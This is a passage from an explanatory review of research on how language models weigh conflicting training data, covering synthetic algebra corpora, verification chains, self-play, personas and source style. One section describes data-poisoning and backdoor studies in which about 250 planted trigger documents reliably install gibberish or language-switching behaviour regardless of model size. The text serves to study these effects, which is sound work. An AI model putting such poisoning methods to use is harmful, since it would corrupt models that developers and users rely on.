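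The latest version measures the family share instead, using two runs of the 86-million-parameter model for each K. The table also gives the odds relative to the null. With four errors, for example, the family share is 36.1 per cent, which gives odds of 0.565 (36.1 to 63.9). The null of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.25 (20 to 80), so the correct answer's odds are 2.26 times what frequency matching would give.

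| Random errors per problem (K) | Null | Family share | Odds relative to null | Family share, equal lengths | Odds relative to null, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 1.29 | 57.3% | 1.34 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 1.63 | 40.9% | 1.38 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 2.26 | 31.4% | 1.83 |

The family share falls as errors increase, but it stays above the null, and the excess grows from 6.3 to 11.6 and then 16.1 percentage points. Percentage points are not an ideal measure when the null changes, because a preference that always multiplied the null odds by 1.29 would give an excess of 6.3, 5.8 and 4.4 points and so would seem to shrink. The ratio of the observed odds to the null odds is a fairer comparison, and it rises too.

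Krestnikov is right to claim only that the excess above the null does not shrink as errors become more common, and not that models prefer correct answers more strongly. On problems where the correct and false completions have equal lengths, the odds hardly change between one error and two. With four errors, the two runs have family shares of 29.2 and 33.6 per cent, or relative odds of 1.65 and 2.02. Both are higher than with one error, but two runs are too few to measure the increase well.

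The number of passes over the corpus also differs, because the number of training steps is fixed. The model makes roughly 33 passes with one error per problem, 22 with two and 13 with four. Memorisation moves the family share towards the null, so the noisier corpora may show a larger preference simply because the model has memorised less of them.

Lack of skill could have a similar effect. A model that gave all the listed answers equal probability would have a family share of about 11 per cent, which is 39 points below the null with one error but only 9 points below it with four. A model that guessed this way on a tenth of the problems and matched frequencies on the rest would have a family share of about 46 per cent with one error and 19 per cent with four. Weak algebra therefore lowers the measured preference more when K is small, which could make a constant preference appear to grow with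 K. Together with memorisation, it could hide a small decline. The excess in the scores does not shrink as K grows, but this doesn't establish how the underlying preference changes.

With four errors for every correct solution in the training data, the correct answer has 36.1 per cent of the listed probability, and each false completion has 7.8 per cent on average. The correct answer would usually rank first, mostly because the errors are so varied. These figures correct the earlier reading of the pair accuracies, which suggested that noise steadily weakened the preference for correct answers.

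### How many documents support a fact

These corpora contain thousands of examples of the same few rules. A fact such as a poet's birthplace doesn't follow from a rule, so a model has to learn it from the documents that state it. For such facts, the number of these documents may matter as much as their share.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared how often models answered trivia questions correctly with how many training documents were relevant to each question. The researchers used software that identifies the people, places and things in a text to count the documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly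 when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55 per cent when there were around 10,000.

Questions about rare facts being harder seems unlikely to be the explanation, because people who answered with the source material in front of them did best on the questions with few relevant documents.

To test the effect of the documents directly, the researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a collection of web pages. They then removed every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30 per cent of the collection, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that had few.

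This is good evidence that models, at least those of that period, need repeated exposure to learn a fact. It doesn't show whether the number of correct examples or their share matters more, because the two rise together within one collection. Kandpal and colleagues also didn't count documents that gave a wrong answer. Their count of correct documents is approximate, since only a third of the sampled documents contained enough information to answer the question.

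*Layer of Truth* (2025) describes an experiment that varies the share of false statements directly. It trains a pretrained model further on texts about a chosen set of facts, with false versions making up, for example, 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent. Each fact has one true continuation and one plausible false one, and the test measures which the model prefers. Mass splitting matters less here because the false statements about a fact all give the same answer. But the model may have read about the same facts in its original training. If it still prefers the truth when half of the new statements are false, that could be because most of the statements it has read overall are correct.

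### Why a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training corpus to change a model's behaviour, seems to suggest that the share of planted documents hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The planted documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if a model produced gibberish after the trigger but behaved normally otherwise.

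About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the attack worked about equally well whenever the model had been trained on the same number of them.

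The poisoning results are consistent with the algebra results. A language model learns which continuations follow a particular text, so the share that matters is the share among documents with a similar beginning. In the poisoning experiments, the trigger occurs only in planted documents, and gibberish always follows it. Planted documents therefore make up 100 per cent of the documents with the trigger. Adding clean text to the corpus leaves that share unchanged, so it shouldn't change what the model predicts after the trigger.

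The number of documents matters because the model has to learn the association from them. Souly and colleagues suggest that this takes a certain number of separate training steps, since an attack needed more examples when many of them fell into the same step. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the larger amount of other text they are trained on. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching attack, so the planted behaviour can fade even without documents that contradict it.

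In the algebra corpora, correct and incorrect solutions answer the same kinds of problem, so they compete. Once a model has enough examples to learn both the true rule and a false one, their relative frequency largely decides which it favours. When the errors are random, the number of different wrong answers also matters. To learn a fact at all, a model first needs enough documents that contain it. If documents disagree about the fact, the relative number supporting each answer should also matter, but counting only the documents that support the correct answer can't test this.

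The poisoning result therefore doesn't show that 250 false documents could change a model's answer to a common question, because the corpus would also contain many documents that give the correct answer. An obscure question is more vulnerable, since a few hundred documents could easily be most of what the corpus contains about it.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested false documents that contain no trigger. At a dose of 1,000, eight models chose the false answer to a direct question 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. In a game where decisions depended on the same information, the models' choices moved towards the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, compared with models trained on matched truthful documents. Some false facts also influenced decisions even when the model answered the direct question correctly.

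Pair accuracy and family share both measure preferences between direct answers, so a high score on either may poorly predict whether a model will use the correct information in other tasks. It can also be hard to decide which documents count as false. In a test based on false posts about bushfires, Tian and Rizoiu found that misleading wording led models to claim that people had been arrested for arson, even when the training posts kept the number at 24 instead of inflating it. A filter that checked only the numbers would have let those posts through.

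## Checks and corrections written into the training text

A false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c can compete with the correct rule in the basic training texts because nothing in them conflicts with it. Outside a textbook, wrong answers often cause problems later. For example, a builder who underestimates a floor area runs out of tiles. If the training text recorded such failures, each false solution would contain a conflict that the correct solutions lack, and a model might learn to favour the correct ones.

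In the first version of the preprint, Krestnikov tried adding observations of the real result, remarks that explain away a failure, and calculations that check the answer to the training text. Only the calculations raised pair accuracy. Even with the calculations, the models had probably learned that a check is harder to predict after a wrong answer, without assigning a lower probability to the wrong answer itself.

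### Observations that contradict the answer

The simplest addition to the training text is a note that gives the real result next to the predicted one. For example, the false multiplication rule a × b = a(b − 1) makes 10 × 5 equal 40, so a note after the solution might read "predicted 40, counted 50". Krestnikov varied the share of examples with such notes from 0 to 50 per cent and found no effect.

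The false rule a × b = a(b − 1) predicts 40 objects for 10 × 5, and a person who counted 50 would give it up. For the model, the note recording the count is more text to predict, and it is easy to predict because the error follows a pattern. The true product exceeds the false one by ab − a(b − 1) = a, so the count is always higher than the prediction by the first number in the problem, which is 10 for 10 × 5 and 6 for 6 × 7. Once a model has learned this, it can predict a failed forecast about as well as a successful one.

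The notes add only one short rule to the description length of the false system, with no extra information to store for each problem. They would add much more if each failure needed a different excuse.

### Remarks that explain the failure

The second experiment varied those excuses. Some false solutions came with ad hoc remarks that explained each failure differently. Others came with a systematic correction that applied to every failure, or with a vague remark that gave no specific reason. If unpredictable excuses count against a false rule, ad hoc remarks should have helped the correct answers most.

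The whole-file loss varied with the type of remark, but pair accuracy in Krestnikov's tests stayed at chance, between 48 and 50 per cent, in every condition.

The two measures disagree because the remarks count towards the whole-file loss. Suppose, for illustration, that a false solution has 80 characters with an average loss of 0.2 bits, or 16 bits in total. Adding a 40-character stock phrase that the model predicts almost perfectly, at 0.02 bits per character, lowers the file's average to 0.14 bits. Adding a new excuse of the same length, at 1 bit per character, raises it to 0.47. In both cases the model predicts the algebra exactly as well as before.

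An ad hoc excuse makes a false document longer to encode. This extra length recurs each time the document appears, and the model can't reduce it by giving the false answer less probability, because that wouldn't make the excuse easier to predict.

### Calculations that check the answer

In chained verification, the solution uses its answer in a second calculation, which comes out right only if the answer was right. In one type, the solution factors an expression and then evaluates both forms at the same value of x. The correct factorisation of x² + 5x + 6 is (x + 2)(x + 3). A false rule might, for example, make the last number too large by one, giving (x + 2)(x + 4).

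| | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | (x + 2)(x + 3) | (x + 2)(x + 4) |
| Original expression at x = 4 | 16 + 20 + 6 = 42 | 16 + 20 + 6 = 42 |
| Factored form at x = 4 | 6 × 7 = 42 | 6 × 8 = 48 |
| Difference | 0 | 6 |

The false rule covers factoring but not evaluation, so the two sides don't match. They would match only if the false system also had its own rules for addition and multiplication.

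This addition raised pair accuracy well above the level for coherent errors without checks. The original baselines came from the wrong corpus. Krestnikov later corrected them, and the table uses the corrected baselines.

| Parameters | Runs | Pair accuracy with checks | Coherent errors without checks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 4 | 70.9% | 47.2% | 23.7 |
| 12 million | 4 | 64.2% | 49.6% | 14.6 |
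| 86 million | 2 | 60.5% | 51.4% | 9.1 |

The averages combine six types of chain whose results differed widely. In the smallest model, pair accuracy ranged from 95.8 per cent for reverse arithmetic to 34.8 per cent for chains that involve a tangent, a line that touches a curve at a point and has the same slope there.

Reverse arithmetic checks a calculation by undoing its steps to see whether they lead back to the starting number. For example, 7 × 6 + 5 is 47, and subtracting 5 and dividing by 6 gives 7. Under the false multiplication rule, the result would be 40, and the same reverse steps would give about 5.83. When the calculation is correct, the check ends with a number the model can copy from the problem instead of an awkward decimal.

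A tangent chain may produce no such conflict. A wrong derivative gives a line with the wrong slope, but the line's equation is consistent with that slope, and the error shows only if someone compares the line with the curve. This is a guess about why the tangent chains did so badly, though another of Krestnikov's figures supports it. In a separate series, models of the same size had a pair accuracy of 35.2 per cent on derivatives with a coherent false rule and no checks, almost the same as on the tangent chains.

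### Did the checks change which answer the model favours?

Two results from the first version suggest that the checks didn't teach the model to doubt the false rule. With the check cut off, pair accuracy in the smallest model was 44.3 per cent instead of 70.9. The benefit also didn't carry over to problems without a check, where some of that doubt should have appeared if the model had learned it.

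The advantage therefore seems to come from the text of the check, and could arise without any preference for correct answers. The model can fill in the second value after a correct factorisation by copying the first, but after a false one it has to multiply, which models of this size do badly. If the model gives each factorisation a probability of 0.5, predicts the check with certainty after the correct one, and spreads its probability evenly over ten possible results after the false one, the correct factorisation with its check is ten times as probable as the false one with its check.

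- The correct solution with its check has a probability of 0.5.
- The false solution with the particular result in the test has a probability of 0.05.
- The false solution with any of the ten results has a total probability of 0.5.

The correct text has the higher probability in every pair, with a realized share of 91 per cent, although the model assigns equal probability to the correct and false factorisations. This is mass splitting, as in the description-length ladder, but here the probability of the false factorisation is divided among results of the check instead of among wrong answers.

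On the same account, the benefit should shrink as models improve. The false result is unpredictable only to a model that can't do the arithmetic, since 6 × 8 is always 48. A model that multiplied reliably would predict both checks equally well, and pair accuracy would return to about 50 per cent. The fall from 70.9 to 60.5 per cent fits this, but Krestnikov declines to interpret the trend because the gap between pair accuracy and family share also shrinks with model size in other conditions.

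None of this is settled, because Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy in this experiment. Measuring the family share as well would take little computation. Each problem has one false answer, so a program could stop at the end of the answer, before the check begins, and calculate the share from two strings. A share clearly above 50 per cent would mean that the checks had made the model favour correct answers. The 44.3 per cent makes this unlikely, but that figure is a pair accuracy, and it comes from the smallest model, where a subtle effect would be hardest to detect.

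A second test would use a corpus with the checks reversed. Checks after false answers would always come out even, and checks after correct answers would end in arbitrary numbers. If pair accuracy then favoured the false answers, the models would be responding to how predictable the check is, regardless of whether the answer is correct.

A check that doesn't change the model's preferences can still be useful to someone who reads it. A program could sample several solutions and discard those in which the two sides of the check disagree. This filter works only if the model does the calculation it writes down. A model can instead write a false factorisation and then put the same value, such as 42, on both sides, because the checks in its training data usually end in matching values.

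### Correct tasks from another domain

Krestnikov also tried leaving the false solutions as they were and mixing in correct tasks from a different domain. The idea is that a false rule might conflict with correct mathematics elsewhere in the corpus, even if no document points out the conflict. Only derivatives benefited noticeably. In the smallest model, their pair accuracy rose from 35.2 per cent without the added tasks to 39.4 with a small amount and 56.0 when the added tasks made up 25 per cent. It fell to 45.4 when the added tasks made up 50 per cent.

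A conflict between domains may have caused the 21-point rise in pair accuracy, but the true rule may also have appeared more often. If the added tasks use any correct derivatives, they raise the true rule's share. In the standard corpus, when all errors followed one rule, a ten-point change in that share moved pair accuracy by about 19 points, so a modest increase in correct derivatives could plausibly account for the rise.

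Neither explanation predicts the fall at the highest amount. Krestnikov suggests that the extra tasks dilute the original ones, so the model trains on them less. A corpus with the same number of correct and false derivatives at every step would separate the effect of other domains from that of frequency. The result is preliminary because it comes from one model size and one type of problem.

### When a model uses the steps it writes

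Checks can improve a model's answers only if the model uses them. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) tested this in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* by giving small transformers two routes to the same answer and making one unreliable. The models learned chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap round after 96 and −1 becomes 96.

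The researchers corrupted some of the chains by replacing numbers with random ones. They replaced one of the first two numbers in the problem at one rate and the 18 in the middle step at another. The final answer stayed correct for the original problem. If the middle step becomes 50 − 19, a model that follows it will answer 31, while a model that recomputes from the problem will answer 96.

With corruption in 1 per cent of problems and 10 per cent of middle steps, the models first relied on the written middle step and got about 90 per cent of final answers right. They then compared the answer from that step with the answer from the problem. When the two agreed, the models gave that answer, and when they disagreed, the models spread their probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. Their uncertainty rose for a time even though the training loss kept falling. Later they ignored the step,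 worked from the problem and got about 99 per cent right.

Wang and colleagues call this middle stage implicit self-verification. They also found that the model's internal activity differed most between consistent and inconsistent chains at about that time. So ordinary next-token training can teach a model to notice a contradiction without instructing it to look for one.

The route the model ended up following depended on the two rates of corruption. The middle columns of the table below can be calculated directly from those rates.

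| Corrupted problems | Corrupted steps | Conflicts where the problem gives the right answer | Conflicts where the step does | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% | 8% | Skips the step |
| 10% | 10% | 47% | 47% | Very uncertain when the two disagree |
| 10% | 1% | 8% | 91% | Follows the step |

In the first and last rows, the model learned to follow whichever source was right more often. The middle row is less impressive than the term "self-verification" suggests, because the model spread its probability over every number, whereas an ideal predictor would divide nearly all of it between the two candidate answers. Wang and colleagues think training had become stuck at that stage. A model with five layers instead of three moved quickly to the final stage and showed no temporary rise in uncertainty, so larger models may hardly need the comparison stage.

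How much the models relied on the written step depended on the problem's difficulty as well as the step's reliability. When the problem involved one more operation, they kept relying on the step at higher rates of corruption. Even with no corruption, they used the step rather than recomputing the answer. A wrong step is therefore most likely to carry through to the answer when the work is hard for the model to redo.

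The important difference from chained verification is that the text in these chains continues with an answer that is correct regardless of the corrupted step, so detecting a conflict helps the model predict that answer. In Krestnikov's chains, the false answer comes first and nothing after the failed check depends on the failure. A better format might continue with a corrected answer whenever the two sides disagree. Comparing them would then help the model predict the text, and its last answer could improve even if its first one didn't. Wang and colleagues used random errors, though, and if the errors followed a fixed rule, the model would still be able to work out the right step from the wrong one.

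### When a check decides what the model trains on

A failed check can affect training more directly if a program uses it to remove wrong answers from the training text. In self-play, a model writes its own tasks, solves them and trains on the solutions that match an answer key. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) tested which errors this process can remove from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters.

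Further training planted two misreadings in the model. One made it read "at most n" as "less than n", so it counted only one number in the list 3, 5, 7 as at most 5, when there are two. The other made it count positions from zero, so it read "the second smallest" as the third smallest. In each round, the model wrote a one-sentence task and a short program to solve it. It then tried the task eight times without seeing the program, and trained on the answers that matched the answer key.

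The experiment varied where the key came from. In one condition, the model wrote the program that the loop ran. In the other, the original model, from before the planting, wrote a program for the same task. The table shows how often the model answered correctly on test items where "at most" and "less than" give different counts.

| Run | Before self-play | Key from the model's own program, three rounds | Key from the original model's program, three rounds |
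|---|---|---|---|
| Strong planting, first run | 3% | 0% | 58% |
| Strong planting, second run | 3% | 1% | 28% |
| Weak planting, first run | 5% | 2% | 23% |
| Weak planting, second run | 5% | 3% | 29% |

Running a program guarantees only that the key matches what the program computes. The model had written its misreading into the program, so the key repeated the misreading in all 431 tasks the researchers could check in the first round of the strongly planted run. This resembles a factorisation check that uses false arithmetic on both sides, where the two sides agree despite the error. The original model's program didn't contain the misreading, and six rounds with its key brought the first run to 88 per cent.

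The original model is very convenient for checking answers because the researchers knew that it lacked the planted error. Chauhan and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what an independent answer key can achieve. Someone who didn't know which errors to look for couldn't be sure that a second model didn't share them.

Python is independent of the model in this sense. The untreated model's answers often rounded 54.5 up to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, 54. Running the code exposed the mistake, and the share of answers that rounded wrongly fell from about 61 to 4 per cent in both runs. A comparison loop that never trained on the relevant cases ended at 37 and 56 per cent, so some of the fall in one run might have happened anyway.

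A correct key had much less effect on the habit of counting from zero. In the first round of the strongly planted run, the key was right on 395 of 428 tasks, but the model almost never produced the right answer. The loop kept only tasks that the model solved between one and seven times out of eight, so only one task about positions got through that round. After six rounds, the model still gave the answer that comes from counting from zero 96 per cent of the time. The habit weakened substantially in one later run, but the researchers couldn't identify why.

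In a self-play loop, the model has to produce a correct answer before checking can select it and make it more common. Krestnikov's models don't face this obstacle, because their training corpora already contain the correct answers.

### Corrections that replace one error with another

A correction that fixes one error can introduce another. As the model recovered from the "at most" misreading, it began to make a new mistake on lists that didn't contain the limit. For example, when asked for prices of at most 16, it sometimes included 17. In the run that reached 88 per cent, the share of answers on such lists that were too high rose from 7 to 46 per cent. When the model gave its single most probable answer, it got 37 of 50 such lists right before the correction and 23 afterwards.

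The training tasks probably contributed to this. The limit was missing from the list in only 4 of 10,924 tasks about "at most". In nearly every other case, the correction meant counting one more value at the edge, and the rule "include the nearest value at or above the limit" fits those tasks as well as the true rule does. The loop also checked only the final answer of each solution. Of 840 training solutions the researchers could analyse, 11 per cent listed a value above the limit and still gave the right count.

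A test using only the items that the old misreading got wrong would have shown almost complete success. Likewise, a model that passes a written algebra check at x = 4 may have learned a rule that happens to work there, so the test set should also include problems on which the false rule and the true one agree.

Chauhan and colleagues tried to fill the gap by asking the model for tasks in which the limit was absent. None of the 2,061 tasks they could check met that condition. The original model succeeded in 27 per cent of cases, so much of the failure came from the planted training. But both models often put the request into the wording of the task instead, with clauses such as "the cap itself does not count". That clause makes "less than" the correct reading, so even an independent key agrees with the planted error. It is still unknown whether tasks with the limit truly absent would prevent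 the new mistake, because the loop never trained on any in those runs.

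## The same question in natural text

Krestnikov also compared random and coherent errors in English text, using descriptions of an invented world and paragraphs from Wikipedia. As in algebra, models did not clearly favour true statements over one consistent set of false ones. The results for more varied errors are weaker or hard to interpret. Both experiments also omit evidence of who wrote the text, which real documents usually contain.

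### An invented world

The invented world, from the first version of the preprint, has 50 animals, plants, minerals and potions. Fifteen rules connect their properties to what an observer would see. For example, in one text a fire crystal has a temperature of 250, which is above 150, so it glows brightly.

The corpus has 100,000 such texts, half of them wrong. In one version of the corpus, the wrong texts have random errors that invert the outcome. In the other, they follow a second set of rules with the thresholds reversed. The smallest model had a pair accuracy of 57.7 per cent with random errors and 46.6 per cent with coherent ones. This 11-point gap is less than a third of the 36-point gap that the first version of the paper reported for algebra.

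The 57.7 per cent is an average of very different results. Pair accuracy was 68.7 per cent for minerals and 62.2 for plants, but only 51.4 for animals and 49.1 for potions. Krestnikov suggests that the effect is weaker because natural language is more varied. The model may also have failed to learn the rules for animals and potions, in which case it would be guessing regardless of the kind of errors in the texts. Training the same model on only correct texts would help distinguish these explanations.

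The result for the coherent condition is less clear than in algebra. The model had lower loss on the false conclusion in slightly more than half of the pairs, but its average loss was lower on the true conclusions. Krestnikov calls the result inconclusive.

A second experiment in this world gave each rule a pool of 16 false conclusions and used between 1 and 16 of them in the corpus, choosing one at random for each wrong text. The middle column shows how much more common the correct conclusion is than each false one when half of the texts are correct.

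| False conclusions per rule | Frequency of the correct conclusion relative to each false one | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 46.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 39.8% |
| 4 | 4 | 50.2% |
| 8 | 8 | 51.4% |
| 16 | 16 | 60.0% |

In algebra, a second false rule raised pair accuracy to 77.6 per cent, as mass splitting predicts. In natural text, a second alternative lowered pair accuracy, and even 16 alternatives raised it only to 60 per cent. Krestnikov attributes the low score for two alternatives to their competing collectively with the correct conclusion. But pair accuracy compares the correct conclusion with one alternative at a time, so their combined frequency shouldn't matter.

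Pair accuracy's bias towards longer strings, which hardly mattered in algebra, might explain part of the result. "Glows brightly" has 14 characters, so at a probability of one half it has a loss of 1 bit, or 0.071 bits per character. A 30-character alternative with half that probability has a loss of 2 bits, but only 0.067 bits per character, so pair accuracy selects the longer string even though it is less probable.

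Poor learning of the rules could also matter. If a model can't distinguish temperatures above the threshold from those below it, it divides its probability between the outcomes that the true rule gives for hot and cold crystals. The correct conclusion then loses much of its advantage over the alternatives.

The models learned which false conclusions were in their corpus. With two alternatives, they favoured the correct conclusion over fully random errors in 97.3 per cent of pairs; with 16, they did so in 81.5 per cent. A model can therefore be very good at rejecting unfamiliar falsehoods but fail to reject those it has read repeatedly. A test that uses only newly invented errors would not detect this failure.

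### Wikipedia paragraphs with the wrong names

For the second kind of text, Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from 10,000 Wikipedia articles and used software to find the names of people, places and other entities. Half of the training paragraphs kept their original names. In the random version, Krestnikov replaced each name in the other half with another of the same type, so "Paris" might become "Kumamoto" in one paragraph and something else in the next. In the coherent version, the replacements followed one fixed mapping across the whole corpus, so "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" became "Tokyo".

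The test gave models the opening of a new paragraph and compared the original continuation with the altered one. Pair accuracy was between 69.5 and 71.5 per cent with random replacements and between 45.9 and 48.7 per cent with the fixed mapping. Only the fixed-mapping result can be interpreted, although the difference looks like the one in algebra.

When names are replaced at random, the probability of a false name is split among thousands of candidates, which inflates pair accuracy. The family share is also misleading. In the test with one replaced name per paragraph, a model trained only on unaltered text had a family share of 5.6 per cent, even though it made the right name roughly 160 times as probable as the average false one. Neither score can show whether contradictory training made a model favour the original text.

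Random replacement also separates names that tend to appear together. An article that mentions France is more likely to mention Paris than Kumamoto, so the original name is easier to predict from the surrounding text. A model could use this pattern without learning that any particular statement was true.

The fixed mapping avoids both problems. Each name has one replacement, and the replacements for names that occurred together also occur together. A model that only matched frequencies would therefore score about 50 per cent. Models trained on equal amounts of original and consistently altered text scored slightly below that, showing no preference for the original.

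This extends the result for coherent errors to sentences that people wrote, with two reservations. First, a fixed mapping doesn't always make a sentence false. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is also true. Second, the models started from random parameters, so they learned about these cities only from this training data. A model also trained on other text about Paris and Tokyo might treat the altered paragraphs differently.

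### Evidence of who is speaking

Krestnikov gives correct and incorrect texts the same format so that nothing before the answer indicates which kind it will be. Real documents are rarely so uniform. Suppose 1,000 documents answer a question and half are wrong. Of the 500 correct documents, 450 are formal reports and 50 are casual posts, and the numbers are reversed for the wrong ones. A model that matches these frequencies exactly will give the correct answer a probability of 90 per cent after a formal opening and 10 per cent after a casual one. It can do this by recognising the kind of document, without any preference for truth.

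*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models generalize truthfulness across subjects by grouping sources of text that share features. It calls each source an agent and each group a persona. A health agency and a newspaper may write about different things, but if both are usually accurate and have a similar style, a model can learn to treat them as one group. The model could then predict accurate statements from a member of the group even on a subject that member hasn't covered.

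The researchers tested the idea with small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic. Each training text named an agent and then gave an equation. Every operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose at random which one to call true. Truthful agents used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20 per cent.

One experiment had seven agents and four operators. Three agents appeared with all four operators, and the other four appeared with only three of the operators. The researchers then tested what the model predicted when those four agents used the missing operator.

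- In the first corpus, two of the three fully observed agents were truthful on every operator and the third was untruthful. The model predicted true answers for a new agent that had been truthful so far, and false answers for one that had been untruthful.
- In the second corpus, each of the three was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. The model now predicted false answers for the most truthful new agent. The observed agent it most resembled used the false meaning of the missing operator.

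Since the researchers assigned the label "true" at random, swapping the labels would leave the experiment essentially unchanged. The model learned which agents tend to agree with one another and extended that agreement to new cases. It would do this just as well for a group of sources with the same false beliefs, and it did extend the untruthful agents' errors.

The model also seems to have computed both answers before giving one. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activity just before the answer. Depending on the agent, the probes recovered the true answer in 92 to 100 per cent of cases and the false one in 79 to 96 per cent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48 per cent.

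Joshi and colleagues assumed that both meanings were equally easy to compute, and they left open whether true answers might be simpler to model in real text. Krestnikov tried to vary how simple the true answers were to model. The two accounts are compatible because a model could use both how regular the answers are and who the source is.

### Training on truthful answers

The evidence from a language model trained on real text is more mixed. Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, a 2023 model trained to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They first trained probes to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. The best probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65 per cent. This was better than guessing, but too low to predict individual answers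 reliably.

They then trained Alpaca further on 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the other 164. The facts in the two sets were unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about climate. Two control runs used ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO to check whether training on any questions and answers would have the same effect. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, including on a separate test of 83 questions about misconceptions.

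| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate test, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The large changes on TruthfulQA suggest that training altered a general tendency rather than teaching one fact at a time. Training on a quarter of the examples worked about as well as training on all of them, which is also what we would expect if the model already had the relevant knowledge. But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer. A model could therefore improve a good deal by learning to contradict the question.

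On the separate test, which was meant to rule out such shortcuts, truthful training added only five points. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend more than ten points either way, so this may not be a real improvement. The fall to 30.7 per cent after untruthful training is much clearer. The experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to repeat misconceptions in general than that it can learn to avoid them.

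### Formal style and agreement with the majority

A more direct experiment is to train a model on conflicting statements written in different styles. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and made two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. For each person, five short biographies gave one version in one style, and five gave the other version in another style. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on these biographies and tested which version it gave the higher probability.

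Because each version appeared equally often and there was only one alternative, the expected score without a preference is 50 per cent.

| First style against second | Model favours the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
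| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media against novel | 50.2% |

The preference is modest on average and uneven. In the comparison of newspapers with novels, it ranges from 80.1 per cent for birth dates to 55.0 per cent for employers. It doesn't seem to come from a match between the training and test styles, because the model still favoured newspapers, at 64.8 per cent, when the test sentences were rewritten in the style of a novel. Three other models of about 7 billion parameters, including two trained mainly for Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media, at rates of 57.2 to 77.3 per cent. In the Pythia series, the preference grew with model size.

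The invented people have no true birth dates, so the model can't have preferred the correct version. Its preference must have come from its earlier training. Li and colleagues suggest that newspapers and scientific reports tend to agree with the rest of the corpus, and that the model learned to give more weight to text that shares their features.

The experiment used invented newspapers, which had no previous reputation, and divided them into groups A and B. A biography might begin with "According to" and the name of one of these newspapers. Some people also had additional biographies that named no source, and each supported one of the two newspapers' versions. At a ratio of 9 to 1, nine of these agreed with the group A newspaper and one with the group B newspaper. The people used for testing had only two biographies, one from each group.

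When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between their versions of the test people's details. As support for group A increased, so did the model's preference for its version, even though each version of a test person's details appeared once. The model had learned from some people which group to favor and applied that preference to others. It also did this when the groups differed only in the volume number of an invented publication, which was below 1,000 for one group and above it for the other.

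The same method could reverse the preference for formal style. Equal support for newspapers and novels brought the score close to 50 per cent, and 9-to-1 support for novels made the model favour them.

Ordinary prediction can explain these results. In the additional biographies, unsourced text agrees with group A nine times out of ten, so the best prediction for an unsourced sentence about someone new is that it will agree with group A too. The model is still matching frequencies, but it is matching how often sources agree rather than how often a particular birth date appears. It would therefore learn to favor a source that repeats a widespread claim, whether the claim is true or false.

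Li and colleagues didn't manipulate the original pretraining corpus, so their explanation for the tendency LLaMA-2 already had remains a hypothesis. They also used only synthetic biographies. Both this experiment and the one with Alpaca used models that are small by current standards, and either effect may differ in size in newer models.

### Common misconceptions as coherent errors

Common misconceptions resemble coherent errors because the people who repeat them give the same wrong answer. If 60 of 100 documents repeat one misconception, it outnumbers the correct answer in the other 40. If those 60 documents were instead split evenly among twenty different mistakes, each mistake would appear in only three, and the correct answer would be the most common.

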